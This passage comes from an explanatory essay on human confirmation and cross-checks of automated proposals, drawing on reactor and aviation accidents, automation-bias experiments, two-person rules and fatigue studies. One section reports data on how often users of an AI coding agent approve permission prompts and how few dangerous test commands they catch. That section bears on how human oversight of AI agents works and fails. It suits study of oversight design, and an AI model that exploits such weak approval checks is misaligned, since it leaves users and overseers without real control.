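The supervisor corrected the error about a minute after it happened. By then both emergency pumps had stopped because their turbines had run too fast, and the two isolation valves that the wrong command had closed would not reopen from the control room. Staff ran to the locked equipment rooms to open the valves and restart the pumps by hand. Both steam generators essentially boiled dry before water reached them, but the crew brought the plant to a stable shutdown without major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity. The investigators concluded that if the equipment had worked properly, pressing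 the wrong buttons would not have significantly affected safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's follow-up review, *Issue 122*, treats the valve failures, the pump failures and the operator's error together as a potential inability to remove the heat that a reactor keeps producing after shutdown.

### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 was descending along a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia. The flight was late and the captain wanted to make up time. When the controller offered a straight-in landing on a different runway than the crew had planned, the two pilots took four seconds to agree. They then had to find the new chart, reprogram the route and lose height faster than planned.

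The new approach used a radio beacon called Rozo, which the paper chart labelled "R". One of the pilots entered "R" in the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. The computer displayed a list of twelve beacons with that identifier. The first was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles away. Rozo was not on the list, because the navigation database stored it under its full name. The pilot chose the first entry and executed the change, and the aircraft turned left towards Bogotá, still descending.

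The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes simulator tests in which entering "R" produced a white dashed line pointing off the map to the east-northeast. The line turned solid and the aircraft began to turn only after the tester pressed "execute". So the 757 had a working select-then-execute step, and its preview showed evidence of the error. The airline also required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course, but the Cali pilots did neither. Aeronautica Civil attributed this mainly to the pressure they had put on themselves by continuing the approach without enough time.

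The pilot wanted Rozo and got Romeo, but for the purposes of a confirmation step this was a mistake rather than a slip, because he entered "R" as he intended and was wrong about what it meant. If the computer had displayed "Go direct to R?", he would have answered yes. He would probably have answered differently to "Turn left towards Bogotá, 130 miles?" Either pilot might also have caught the error by studying the dashed line.

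The accident also shows that whether a check catches an error depends on which evidence the pilot uses. Both beacons transmitted on 274 kilohertz and identified themselves in Morse code as "R", so a pilot who checked the frequency and the letter would have found that both matched. The coordinates would have exposed the error, because the beacons are more than one degree of latitude and two degrees of longitude apart.

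The pilots soon realised that something was wrong. The first officer asked where they were, and after the aircraft had flown east for about a minute they turned back towards the runway. But by then a mountain lay between them and the airport, and they were still descending. The aircraft hit it at about 8,900 feet, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

At Davis-Besse too, someone noticed and reversed the error within minutes, but this did not reopen the valves. Turning back likewise did not return flight 965 to its original path. A designer who relies on people noticing a wrong action afterwards needs to know whether undoing it will restore the situation. If it won't, the check before the action has to catch more of the errors.

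### Forty-eight students alone and forty-eight pairs

We can learn from accidents how a confirmation step failed, but not how often it works. Skitka tested several possible remedies in a second experiment, using the same simplified flight simulator as the study of eighty students. Of the 144 undergraduates who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" operated the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also did 75 multiplication problems, which represented a real co-pilot's other duties.

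Each crew received one of three kinds of training. Crews given normal training learned that they could check the automated aid's directives against the gauges and map. A second group learned that they must check every directive. A third group got the same instruction, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

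Over four trials, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and nearly 80 percent followed at least two. Only training had a significant effect, while the "Verify" prompt and the presence of a second person did not.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Normal: told they could verify | 3.84 |
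| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about the errors, and to verify | 2.59 |

The result for normal training is very close to the 3.92 in Skitka's first experiment, which suggests the measure is fairly stable. The reminder worked poorly even though conditions should have favored it, because the students again knew that the gauges and map were reliable and could check them at a glance.

Skitka reports an F value (the differences between groups compared with the variation within them) of 12.80 for training, but her standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8 if each kind of training had 32 crews. With the lower value, the improvement from 3.84 to 2.59 is still statistically significant, but the difference between 3.31 and 2.59, which she also reports as significant, would not be. So explaining the errors probably does help compared with normal training, but it's less clear that it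 helps more than a firm instruction to verify.

The null results are also weak evidence of no effect. The report gives no averages for crews with and without the prompt, or for individuals and pairs. With 48 crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half an error out of six. It is fair to conclude that the word "Verify" does not greatly reduce errors, but it may still reduce them slightly.

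None of the measures significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is unsurprising for the prompt, because it appeared only with a directive, and the aid issues no directive for an event it misses. Any confirmation step that appears only after a machine proposes an action has the same limit.

The benefit of training may also fade. Skitka's students used their training in the same session they received it, and a student who has just heard about commission errors can probably guess what the experimenter is looking for. American Airlines had given its pilots similar warnings in recurrent training, using the 1992 crash of a Thai Airways Airbus near Kathmandu, in which the crew kept working with the flight computer while the aircraft flew towards high ground. Well over 95 percent of the airline's pilots attended, probably including both pilots of flight 965. Aeronautica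 Civil concluded that telling crews about the hazards of relying too much on automation is not enough. The crash of flight 965 shows that a crew can know about an error and still make it under pressure, though it can't show that the training did no good, since nobody counts the flights on which it worked.

### What repetition does to a prompt

Skitka's crews worked for a single session, but an operator may see the same prompt for years. This leads to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a frequent prompt that is nearly always harmless. Some habituation is useful, because nobody could run a reactor while giving full attention to every box on the screen. But it becomes a problem when a proposal is wrong, because the prompt looks the same as usual.

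Anthropic, an AI company, has published approval rates for Claude Code, its coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent.

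An approval rate alone is weak evidence of attention, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent of them. Testing whether people are checking requires inserting a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic reports a study that did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

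Habituation could explain that decline, but so could tiredness, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in the session, testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, perhaps because they were already in the habit of clicking "yes". They also had less reason to check, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk.

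These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company published them to support a change in which it has a commercial interest, replacing most of the prompts with an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through, or about 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, so the human check mostly duplicated the automated one.

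Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may reject a reasonable plan because they want something slightly different. A plan is also easier to judge because users can compare it with what they asked for, while judging a single command may require technical knowledge and some idea of what came before it.

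Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the confirmation step. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A reactor operator normally can't turn off a confirmation step but can confirm an action without reading the prompt. This has much the same effect and is harder for a supervisor to notice.

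The 13.6 percent figure probably does not apply to a control room, where operators hold licences, work under supervision and face much worse consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the low starting point and the decline over a session are reasons to measure how well operators check proposed actions, rather than assume they check well because they press the confirm button.

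### A thousand proposals

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The operator confirms every one that they don't reject. They properly check 30 percent of the proposals, and a proper check reveals 90 percent of errors. If the operator is no more likely to check a wrong proposal than a right one, the number of errors caught is

20 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 5.4,

and the other 14.6 go through. The gate has reduced the error rate among approved proposals from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent. A record of approvals would still show that a person had confirmed every action the plant carried out.

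Doubling the share of proposals that the operator checks, from 30 to 60 percent, would catch 5.4 more errors, while making the checks perfect would catch only 0.6 more. A second "are you sure?" prompt would catch no more errors unless it led the operator to check a reading. If the operator caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6 percent, the confirmation step would stop 2.7 of the 20 errors.

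The figure of 5.4 assumes that checks are spread evenly, and the true figure could be higher or lower. An experienced operator may sense that a proposal is odd and check it more carefully, which would catch more errors. But wrong proposals may also cluster in unusual and busy periods, when the operator has the least time to check, as with the wrong turn at Cali.

Rare errors make this harder because the operator gets little reward for checking. They find one error for every 56 checks, or about one for every 185 proposals. At ten proposals a shift, that is one error caught every 18 shifts or a little more. An operator could reasonably start to wonder whether the checks are worth the trouble, even if a single wrong action would be serious enough to justify all of them.

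The other difficulty is interpreting a disagreement between the operator and the machine. Suppose the operator misreads a gauge in 5 percent of the checks on correct proposals and wrongly disagrees with the machine. If the operator checks 300 proposals, of which 6 are wrong and 294 are right, the checks produce an average of 5.4 correct disagreements and 14.7 mistaken ones, so the machine is right in nearly three out of four disagreements. If 200 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, 300 checks by the same operator would produce an average of 54 correct disagreements and 12 mistaken ones, so the operator would be right in about four out of five.

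An operator who works with a very reliable machine can learn to distrust their own objections. They may look at the right gauge, see that it contradicts the proposal, assume they have misread it and press "confirm". When errors are rare, a disagreement should lead to a second reading, preferably from a different instrument. At Davis-Besse or Cali, this check might have taken only a few seconds, but someone would have had to know which reading to look at.

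## A second person checking the same proposal

At Davis-Besse, a second person approved the action before the operator pressed the wrong buttons. At Cali, the crew skipped the second pilot's approval. Nuclear plants and airlines still rely heavily on having a second person, under several arrangements that are all called a two-person rule but guard against different things.

### Five arrangements called a two-person rule

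The best-known form of second-person check is joint authorisation, as when two officers must each turn a key to launch a nuclear missile. It protects against sabotage and coercion because nobody can launch the missile alone. It protects much less against honest mistakes, since two officers who receive the same false warning may both turn their keys.

Keeping two people in the cockpit also protects against a pilot who means harm. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. European airlines then began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, usually by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left, though regulators later relaxed the rule. The attendant can let the other pilot back in but is not expected to notice a wrong entry in the flight computer.

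Peer checks, independent verification, and challenge and response are meant to catch errors. In a peer check, a second person watches and agrees before the first one acts. In independent verification, a second person determines the state of the equipment without relying on the first person's finding. Both are among the techniques used to reduce human error at American nuclear sites, for which the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) is a general reference. In challenge and response, a cockpit routine, one pilot reads out a checklist item, and the other looks at the switch or instrument and answers with its state.

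A peer check happens early enough to stop an error, which matters if the action is hard to undo. But the colleague doing the check has usually heard the operator's reasons and is looking at a control the operator has already chosen. Independent verification separates the two people, often in time as well as place, so the verifier is less likely to adopt the operator's assumptions. But it normally happens after the action, so it can only shorten the time a valve spends in the wrong position.

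Some actions can't wait for that, such as fitting a temporary wire that could shut down critical equipment if it went in the wrong place. For these actions, American nuclear practice combines the two methods. The operator and the verifier each identify the component separately and agree on what to do, then the verifier watches the operator do it.

These checks can all be done correctly without anyone testing the machine's diagnosis. In the example of the drifted level sensor, a peer checker confirms that the operator's hand is on the right bypass valve, and another operator later independently confirms that the bypass is open and the feed valve is shut. Both are right, but the crew has isolated a healthy demineraliser. Someone would have caught the error only if the check had included the drain tank.

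### What independence is worth

The Department of Energy (1993) justifies independent verification by arguing that any operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The arithmetic supports this, provided the checks really are independent. Suppose one person finds 60 percent of a machine's wrong proposals, and a colleague also finds 60 percent. If their misses are unrelated, the share that at least one of them finds is

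1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84.

Social loafing would lower this figure. If each person's rate drops from 60 to 45 percent, the pair finds 1 − (0.55 × 0.55), or about 70 percent, which is still more than the 60 percent one person finds at full effort. Each person's rate would have to drop to about 37 percent before the pair did no better than one person at full effort.

A shared blind spot can do as much harm even when neither person makes less effort. Suppose that 30 of every 100 wrong proposals can be detected only on an instrument that neither person thinks to consult. Each person still finds 60 of the other 70. If the 10 that each person misses are unrelated, only one or two of those 70 get past both people, so the pair finds about 69 of the 100. Adding more colleagues with the same habits could never raise this above 70.

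| Two people checking 100 wrong proposals | Each finds | Together they find |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, unrelated misses | 60 | 84 |
| Reduced effort, unrelated misses | 45 | 70 |
| Full effort, 30 errors invisible to both | 60 | 69 |
| Reduced effort, 30 errors invisible to both | 45 | 61 |

A pair with only reduced effort or only a shared blind spot still does about 10 points better than one person, but a pair with both does barely better. If two people miss exactly the same 40 errors, the second person adds nothing, however hard they both work.

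These figures also assume that the operator always heeds the colleague's objections. The operator finds 60 errors alone, and the colleague finds another 24 that the operator missed. If the operator heeds only half of those 24 objections, the pair stops 72 errors instead of 84.

### Pairs in a simulated chemical plant

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, three psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, measured how much less effort people put into a check when they share it. Their 2016 conference paper, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describes an experiment with 36 people, 35 of them students. Each participant sat at a simplified version of a chemical plant's control panel, where they ordered chemicals by doing sums, changed coolant by operating valves in sequence, and supervised an automated system.

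The automated system displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it proposed to take. Participants could click to check two raw parameters, and could take manual control if the system was wrong. If they did nothing for five seconds, the screen moved on to the next case, which made the procedure closer to a timed veto than to consent, in the terms used for reactor software.

Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system and that only their joint result would count. The partners sat on opposite sides of a partition, were not allowed to talk, and could not tell what the other had checked. The system made 144 proposals over 48 minutes, all of them correct, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

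People working alone fully checked an average of 112 proposals, or 78 percent. People in pairs checked 85 each, or 59 percent. On average, at least one partner in a pair opened both readings for 125 proposals, or 87 percent. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person.

That conclusion is a little more pessimistic than the averages justify. The number of unchecked proposals fell by 40 percent, from about 32 to 19. If the partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 proposals. The pairs therefore achieved roughly half of the gain expected from independent checking. With only 36 people in the experiment, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

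If two people each checked 59 percent of proposals at random, together they would cover 83 percent, slightly less than the 87 percent the pairs covered. Partners therefore showed no sign of tending to skip the same proposals, and the whole loss seems to come from reduced effort. But the experiment was unlikely to reveal shared blind spots, because participants had learned which two readings would settle each diagnosis. In a real control room, two people can check conscientiously and still both choose an uninformative gauge.

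The change in checking over time is more worrying than the average. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people in pairs checked slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes and nearly vanished for most of the rest of the session. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue over a working shift. The loafing would have been hard to discover by asking participants, since the two groups reported similar motivation and feelings of responsibility for doing the task well.

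Two earlier experiments with much the same set-up, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013, found that people checked less and were more likely to make omission errors when they believed a partner was checking too. Neither experiment could show whether the pair still did better overall, because people working alone checked almost everything, which left little room for improvement.

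Cymek then ran two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which the automation did sometimes fail. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer failures than participants working alone. Even combined, the partners' results were no better than one person's.

This result is worse than the arithmetic predicts. If each person's detection rate falls from 60 to 45 percent, which is also a 25 percent drop, the pair still finds more failures than one person working alone. With a loss of that size, two independent checkers do worse than one only if the person working alone finds more than about 89 percent of failures. So either the lone participants found nearly every failure, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to detect a moderate gain.

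Another group of pairs expected individual feedback after the session. They checked about as often as people working alone, found failures at a similar rate, and did better as a team than one person did. This is encouraging because telling people how they each performed is easy. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Individual feedback may have helped the pairs because it fixes a problem specific to sharing, where a joint score conceals who did the work. However, participants expected this feedback within the hour, and might respond less to an annual review.

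### When leaving it to a colleague is reasonable

Part of social loafing follows from the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile, rather than from laziness. In the first example of that rule, an operator working alone should check proposals when more than 1.1 percent of them are wrong. If a colleague already catches 60 percent of the errors, the operator's check matters only for the other 40 percent, so the threshold rises to about 2.8 percent.

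If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, an operator working alone should therefore check every proposal, while an operator with a diligent colleague doesn't need to. If the colleague reasons the same way, nobody checks. Cymek and colleagues draw on a similar explanation by the psychologists Karau and Williams, who argued that people put effort into a group task only to the extent that they expect it to make a difference. One careful person can usually do all the checking, so a second person has some reason to doubt that their checks matter.

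The incentive is weaker still for someone who checks after a colleague. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and the first checker stops 12 of the wrong ones. The second checker then sees 988 proposals, of which 8 are wrong. If both catch 60 percent of the errors they see, the first finds one error in about every 83 proposals and the second finds one in about every 206. A better first checker leaves fewer errors for the second to find, so the second has more reason to think the work is already done.

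In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated how a group's size affects its reliability. As Cymek and colleagues describe his calculation, if each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent, a crew of two or three does better than one person, but a larger crew eventually does worse. The decline starts sooner with the checker who finds 60 percent of errors when working alone. If everyone's rate drops by 15 points for each colleague added, two people find 70 percent of errors, three find 66 percent and four find 48 percent. A manager who responds to an accident by requiring another signature may therefore make another accident more likely, though the size of the drop in a trained crew is unknown.

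### Where two airline pilots look

In a NASA study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues examined automation bias in aircrews, who train extensively to work together and so might be expected to avoid loafing. According to Cymek and colleagues, crews had no obvious advantage over individuals in avoiding omission or commission errors. Skitka's student pairs did no better than individuals either. We can't tell from error counts whether the second person stopped looking or looked in the same place as the first.

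In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) fitted eye-tracking glasses to 17 crews. Each crew was a captain and a first officer who flew Boeing 737s for one of two large British airlines. In a full-motion simulator, each crew flew four routine arrivals into London Heathrow, swapping roles so that each pilot served once as pilot flying and once as pilot monitoring with the autopilot on, and did the same with it off. Jarvis measured how long the pilots looked at each instrument during 375 seconds of each arrival.

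The attitude indicator shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, while the navigation display shows where it is going.

| Average seconds spent looking, out of 375 | Flown by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude indicator, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

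With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude indicator much less and at the navigation display much more. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way, rather than compensating with closer watch on the attitude indicator. The two pilots' viewing times for that instrument added up to an average of 88 seconds out of 375, so on average neither pilot was looking at it for at least 287 seconds, and for longer if they sometimes looked at the same moment.

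Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring. Both pilots may be working hard and paying attention to the same thing, which distinguishes it from social loafing. He explains that pilots learn what to expect from each instrument. When the autopilot is flying well, a glance at the attitude indicator almost never reveals anything that needs action, so both pilots gradually stop giving it priority. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has advised pilots to watch their instruments under autopilot just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considers this unrealistic, because pilots would need to make a constant conscious effort to overcome what they keep learning from experience.

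He also questions how investigators explain accidents. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crew errors. Jarvis points out that such findings usually rest on the crew having failed to notice something, without any record of where the pilots were looking. If both pilots were attentive but watching the same display, telling crews to monitor harder won't help much. Assigning each pilot different displays might help more, although a pilot who misses something would then have less backup.

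Nothing went wrong with the aircraft in these arrivals, so the study shows an opportunity for both pilots to miss an error but no case in which they did. Paying more attention to navigation may be sensible on a busy arrival, and an experienced pilot can check an aircraft's attitude at a glance. Still, the 32 pilots whose data Jarvis could use had flown for airlines for about 15 years on average, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the pattern they shared.

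### TransAsia 235, 2015

On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Airways flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72-600, took off from Songshan Airport in Taipei. During the climb, the right propeller feathered: its blades turned edge-on to the airflow. Feathering reduces drag after an engine failure, but a feathered propeller no longer pulls the aircraft forward. AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016), an account of the final report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, attributes the event to a possible intermittent fault in the unit that controls automatic feathering.

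The left engine was working, and the cockpit indications correctly pointed to a problem on the right. The crew should have followed a procedure to identify the fault before shutting down an engine. According to FlightGlobal, they did not carry out the required procedures, and the pilot flying reduced power on the left engine. He then shut it down 46 seconds after the right propeller had feathered, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). The aircraft crashed into the Keelung River about three minutes after take-off, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

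In this case, the crew failed to cross-check an action that one of them had chosen. This was not automation bias, although it involved a modern cockpit and an automatic system that had misbehaved. The pilot did not follow wrong advice from a machine, and the machine had signaled the problem. If he had believed the display, he would have kept the left engine running.

The second person was well qualified to stop it. The pilot in the right-hand seat was another experienced captain, and Fear of Landing's *Losing Two Functional Engines* (2016) reports a third pilot on board. In a case study of the accident, Albright thinks the right-seat pilot could have been more assertive. Having two captains at the controls may also have made it less clear who should overrule whom, though this is only a guess. When one pilot already has a hand on the lever, someone has to both notice the error and get that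 pilot to stop.

The captain recognised his mistake eight seconds before the crash. Chen and Jiang, in the South China Morning Post, quote him as saying he had "pulled back the wrong side throttle". They add that he had failed a simulator check the previous year, during his test for promotion to captain, because he did not know enough about engine flameout. The council also criticised the airline's management and the Taiwanese regulator's oversight. A better cross-check might have saved the flight, but the airline was relying on it to make up for the captain's known weakness.

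### One pilot awake in cruise

If a second pilot catches fewer errors than expected, an airline might ask whether it always needs one. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during part of a long cruise while the other flies alone. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports that Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to examine whether its rules could allow single-pilot operations.

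Supporters of the proposal argue that little happens in cruise and that automation already does most of the flying. They say airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights, which would save money and ease pilot shortages. They also see the change as the next step in a long trend toward smaller crews, since a cockpit in the 1950s could hold two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. One pilot may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would extend that rest to two hours or more.

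EASA commissioned a study of the idea from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) went through the events a crew might face in cruise and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on interviews, a survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. According to EASA, the researchers ran one set in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich.

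They found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check the rest of their own work. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned and the two went through the decision together. This is a single case, but self-checking handles this kind of error badly because the pilot who made the choice had no reason to doubt it.

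Waking the second pilot doesn't immediately restore the check. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the returning pilot also has to learn what has happened. A sleeping pilot also can't notice that the other has fallen ill. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. They also found no monitoring equipment that could match a human colleague.

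Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. In the experiment that measured workload in ordinary cruise, lone pilots rated theirs as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire no worse after an interrupted rest than in normal operations, though the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Few crews took part, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

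Accident records are not much help here either. In September 2026, the FAA said it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA found these jets had about twice the accident rate of some other Citations when both were flown by one pilot. The comparison doesn't include flights with two pilots, so it can't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

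Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two, but they did not show that it would be less safe. They could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them the details. They also did not foresee the expected savings unless regulators extended the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

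EASA has responded by turning to new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor the crew's alertness. It wants to see this technology proven with two pilots on board before it considers removing one. Testing this way is safe, but it measures what the equipment adds to two pilots. To replace the second pilot, the equipment would have to catch the errors that pilot would have caught, including errors in what the aircraft's own systems propose.

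## Fatigue and the checking of automated advice

A pilot left alone during a long cruise would often be flying at night, and reactor crews and air traffic controllers already work through the night. Surprisingly, the most direct experiment on fatigue and the checking of automated advice found that people checked a machine's proposals more carefully at night than during the day, but it tested only some of the ways people get tired at work.

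### Kinds of fatigue

In 2024 an expert panel advising the FAA on air traffic controllers' working hours used a broad definition of fatigue: a state of reduced mental or physical capability that can come from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the body clock or workload. These causes often occur together on a night shift, but they have different remedies.

Sleep loss can come from one long stretch awake or from several short nights, and only sleep cures it. Separately, the body clock makes people least alert before dawn, even if they slept well the previous afternoon. Vigilance, or sustained attention to a display, also declines over a long watch at any hour, which is why American air traffic controllers nominally spend no more than two hours at a position before a break.

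Habituation, or weariness with repeated prompts, is a separate problem that a night's sleep may not help much, because the prompt is just as familiar the next morning.

These causes can make each other worse. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which sleep deprivation harmed performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. The same analysis found that sleep loss harmed simple tasks, such as watching for a signal, much more than complex ones. This matters for control rooms, where diagnosing a fault is complex but noticing it may be simple.

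### Why tired people might check less

The usual argument is that tired people try to save effort, so they check the machine's proposals less and approve more of its mistakes.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In a 1998 experiment by Hockey, Wastell and Sauer, people who had lost a night's sleep kept up their diagnosis of faults in a simulated plant, but switched to less demanding ways of gathering information. However, people can also save effort on one task to put more into another, as when a tired driver stops talking to passengers to concentrate on the road.

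The second premise depends on what the operator would otherwise be doing. Watching a steady display is hard for a sleepy person, so opening a few readings may be a relief. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the loss from a wrong action, L, as well as the effort of checking, c. Fatigue probably raises c, but it can also raise L because a tired crew may be slower to recover from a wrong action, and an operator who knows this has a reason to check more.

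Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. An operator can approve a mistake because they did not open the readings or because they did not understand them, and fatigue could affect the two differently.

### Thirty-two students at four in the morning

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested the argument with 32 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated life-support plant that normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits by itself. When a valve leaked or something else broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

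Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault. The other half had a highly automated aid that also carried out the necessary steps once they confirmed its diagnosis. Both groups could verify any diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. As side tasks, they logged the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon to confirm a communication link.

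The students trained for four hours and passed a test before the experiment. Each then worked one session by day, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and one at night, from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available only in the middle three. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in each session, so each student had seen 36 before it gave a wrong one at the end of the last aided block of the second session. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

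| Measure | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and made fewer commission errors. The extra three seconds alone are weak evidence of more checking, since a sleepy person may just be slow, but slowness can't explain why the students opened more of the readings. Which aid the students had made no significant difference to either result.

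An increase from 92 to 97 percent looks too small to account for a drop from seven errors to one, but the average hides a difference among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day. The nine who rejected it had opened every reading they needed, while the seven who followed it had opened only 61.5 percent on average and had been checking less and less over the blocks. The students at night showed no such decline. These results also support Skitka's conclusion that commission errors come mainly from not looking.

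The error counts are small, however. Each student met one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison is between two groups of 16 different people. An exact test gives a probability of about 4 percent that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as seven errors against one. With two errors at night instead of one, the probability would be about 11 percent, which researchers would not normally call significant. The result is good evidence against sleep loss greatly increasing automation bias, but weaker evidence that sleep loss reduces it.

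The extra care also had drawbacks. At night, the students rated their effort higher and took longer to confirm the communication link, and this delay grew as the session went on. They logged carbon dioxide about as reliably as by day, so only one of the two side tasks clearly suffered. In a control room, the task that suffers might be responding to the next alarm.

With the more automated aid, the students diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day. When the researchers removed it for the last block, these students had considerably more trouble at night than by day. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults did not show this pattern. The statistical support is borderline, but designers face a plausible risk that the aid that best protects a tired crew may also leave it least prepared for the aid's failure.

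### The compensation account

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their results with Hockey's 1997 theory that people under strain protect the goal they consider most important by working harder at it and letting lesser goals slip. The students knew they were tired, regarded fault diagnosis as the main job, and spent their remaining effort there.

Other motives could have contributed. Some studies have found that people take fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep, and a cautious person is less willing to accept a diagnosis without checking it. The clicking may also have helped the students stay awake. Reichenbach and colleagues acknowledge that if this was the main reason, the effect should appear mostly when people have little else to do. The experiment can't separate these motives.

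All of them depend on conditions that a working night shift may not offer. The researchers paid the students €150 for the whole study, and the students had to get through only one bad night before they could go home and sleep. They had just heard a warning to check the aid. A new fault occurred about every seven minutes and set off an alarm. An operator on the fourth night of a quiet week has less reason to make a special effort and far fewer occasions to make one.

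Operators who compensate for fatigue before an action may also fail to do so afterwards. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* describes a laboratory experiment suggesting that sleep deprivation makes it harder for people to adapt to the unexpected. In a second account, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university stresses the need to learn from the consequences of one's own actions as circumstances change. In the case of the leaking demineraliser, a tired operator might check the diagnosis carefully, approve the bypass, and then be slow to accept that the collecting tank is still losing water.

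### Five in the morning after a night in bed

Clegg and colleagues used the same simulated plant to study the effect of the body clock without a night of lost sleep. Forty-nine people ran the plant at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Nobody had to stay up for the early session, though people who normally get up at eight had presumably slept less than usual.

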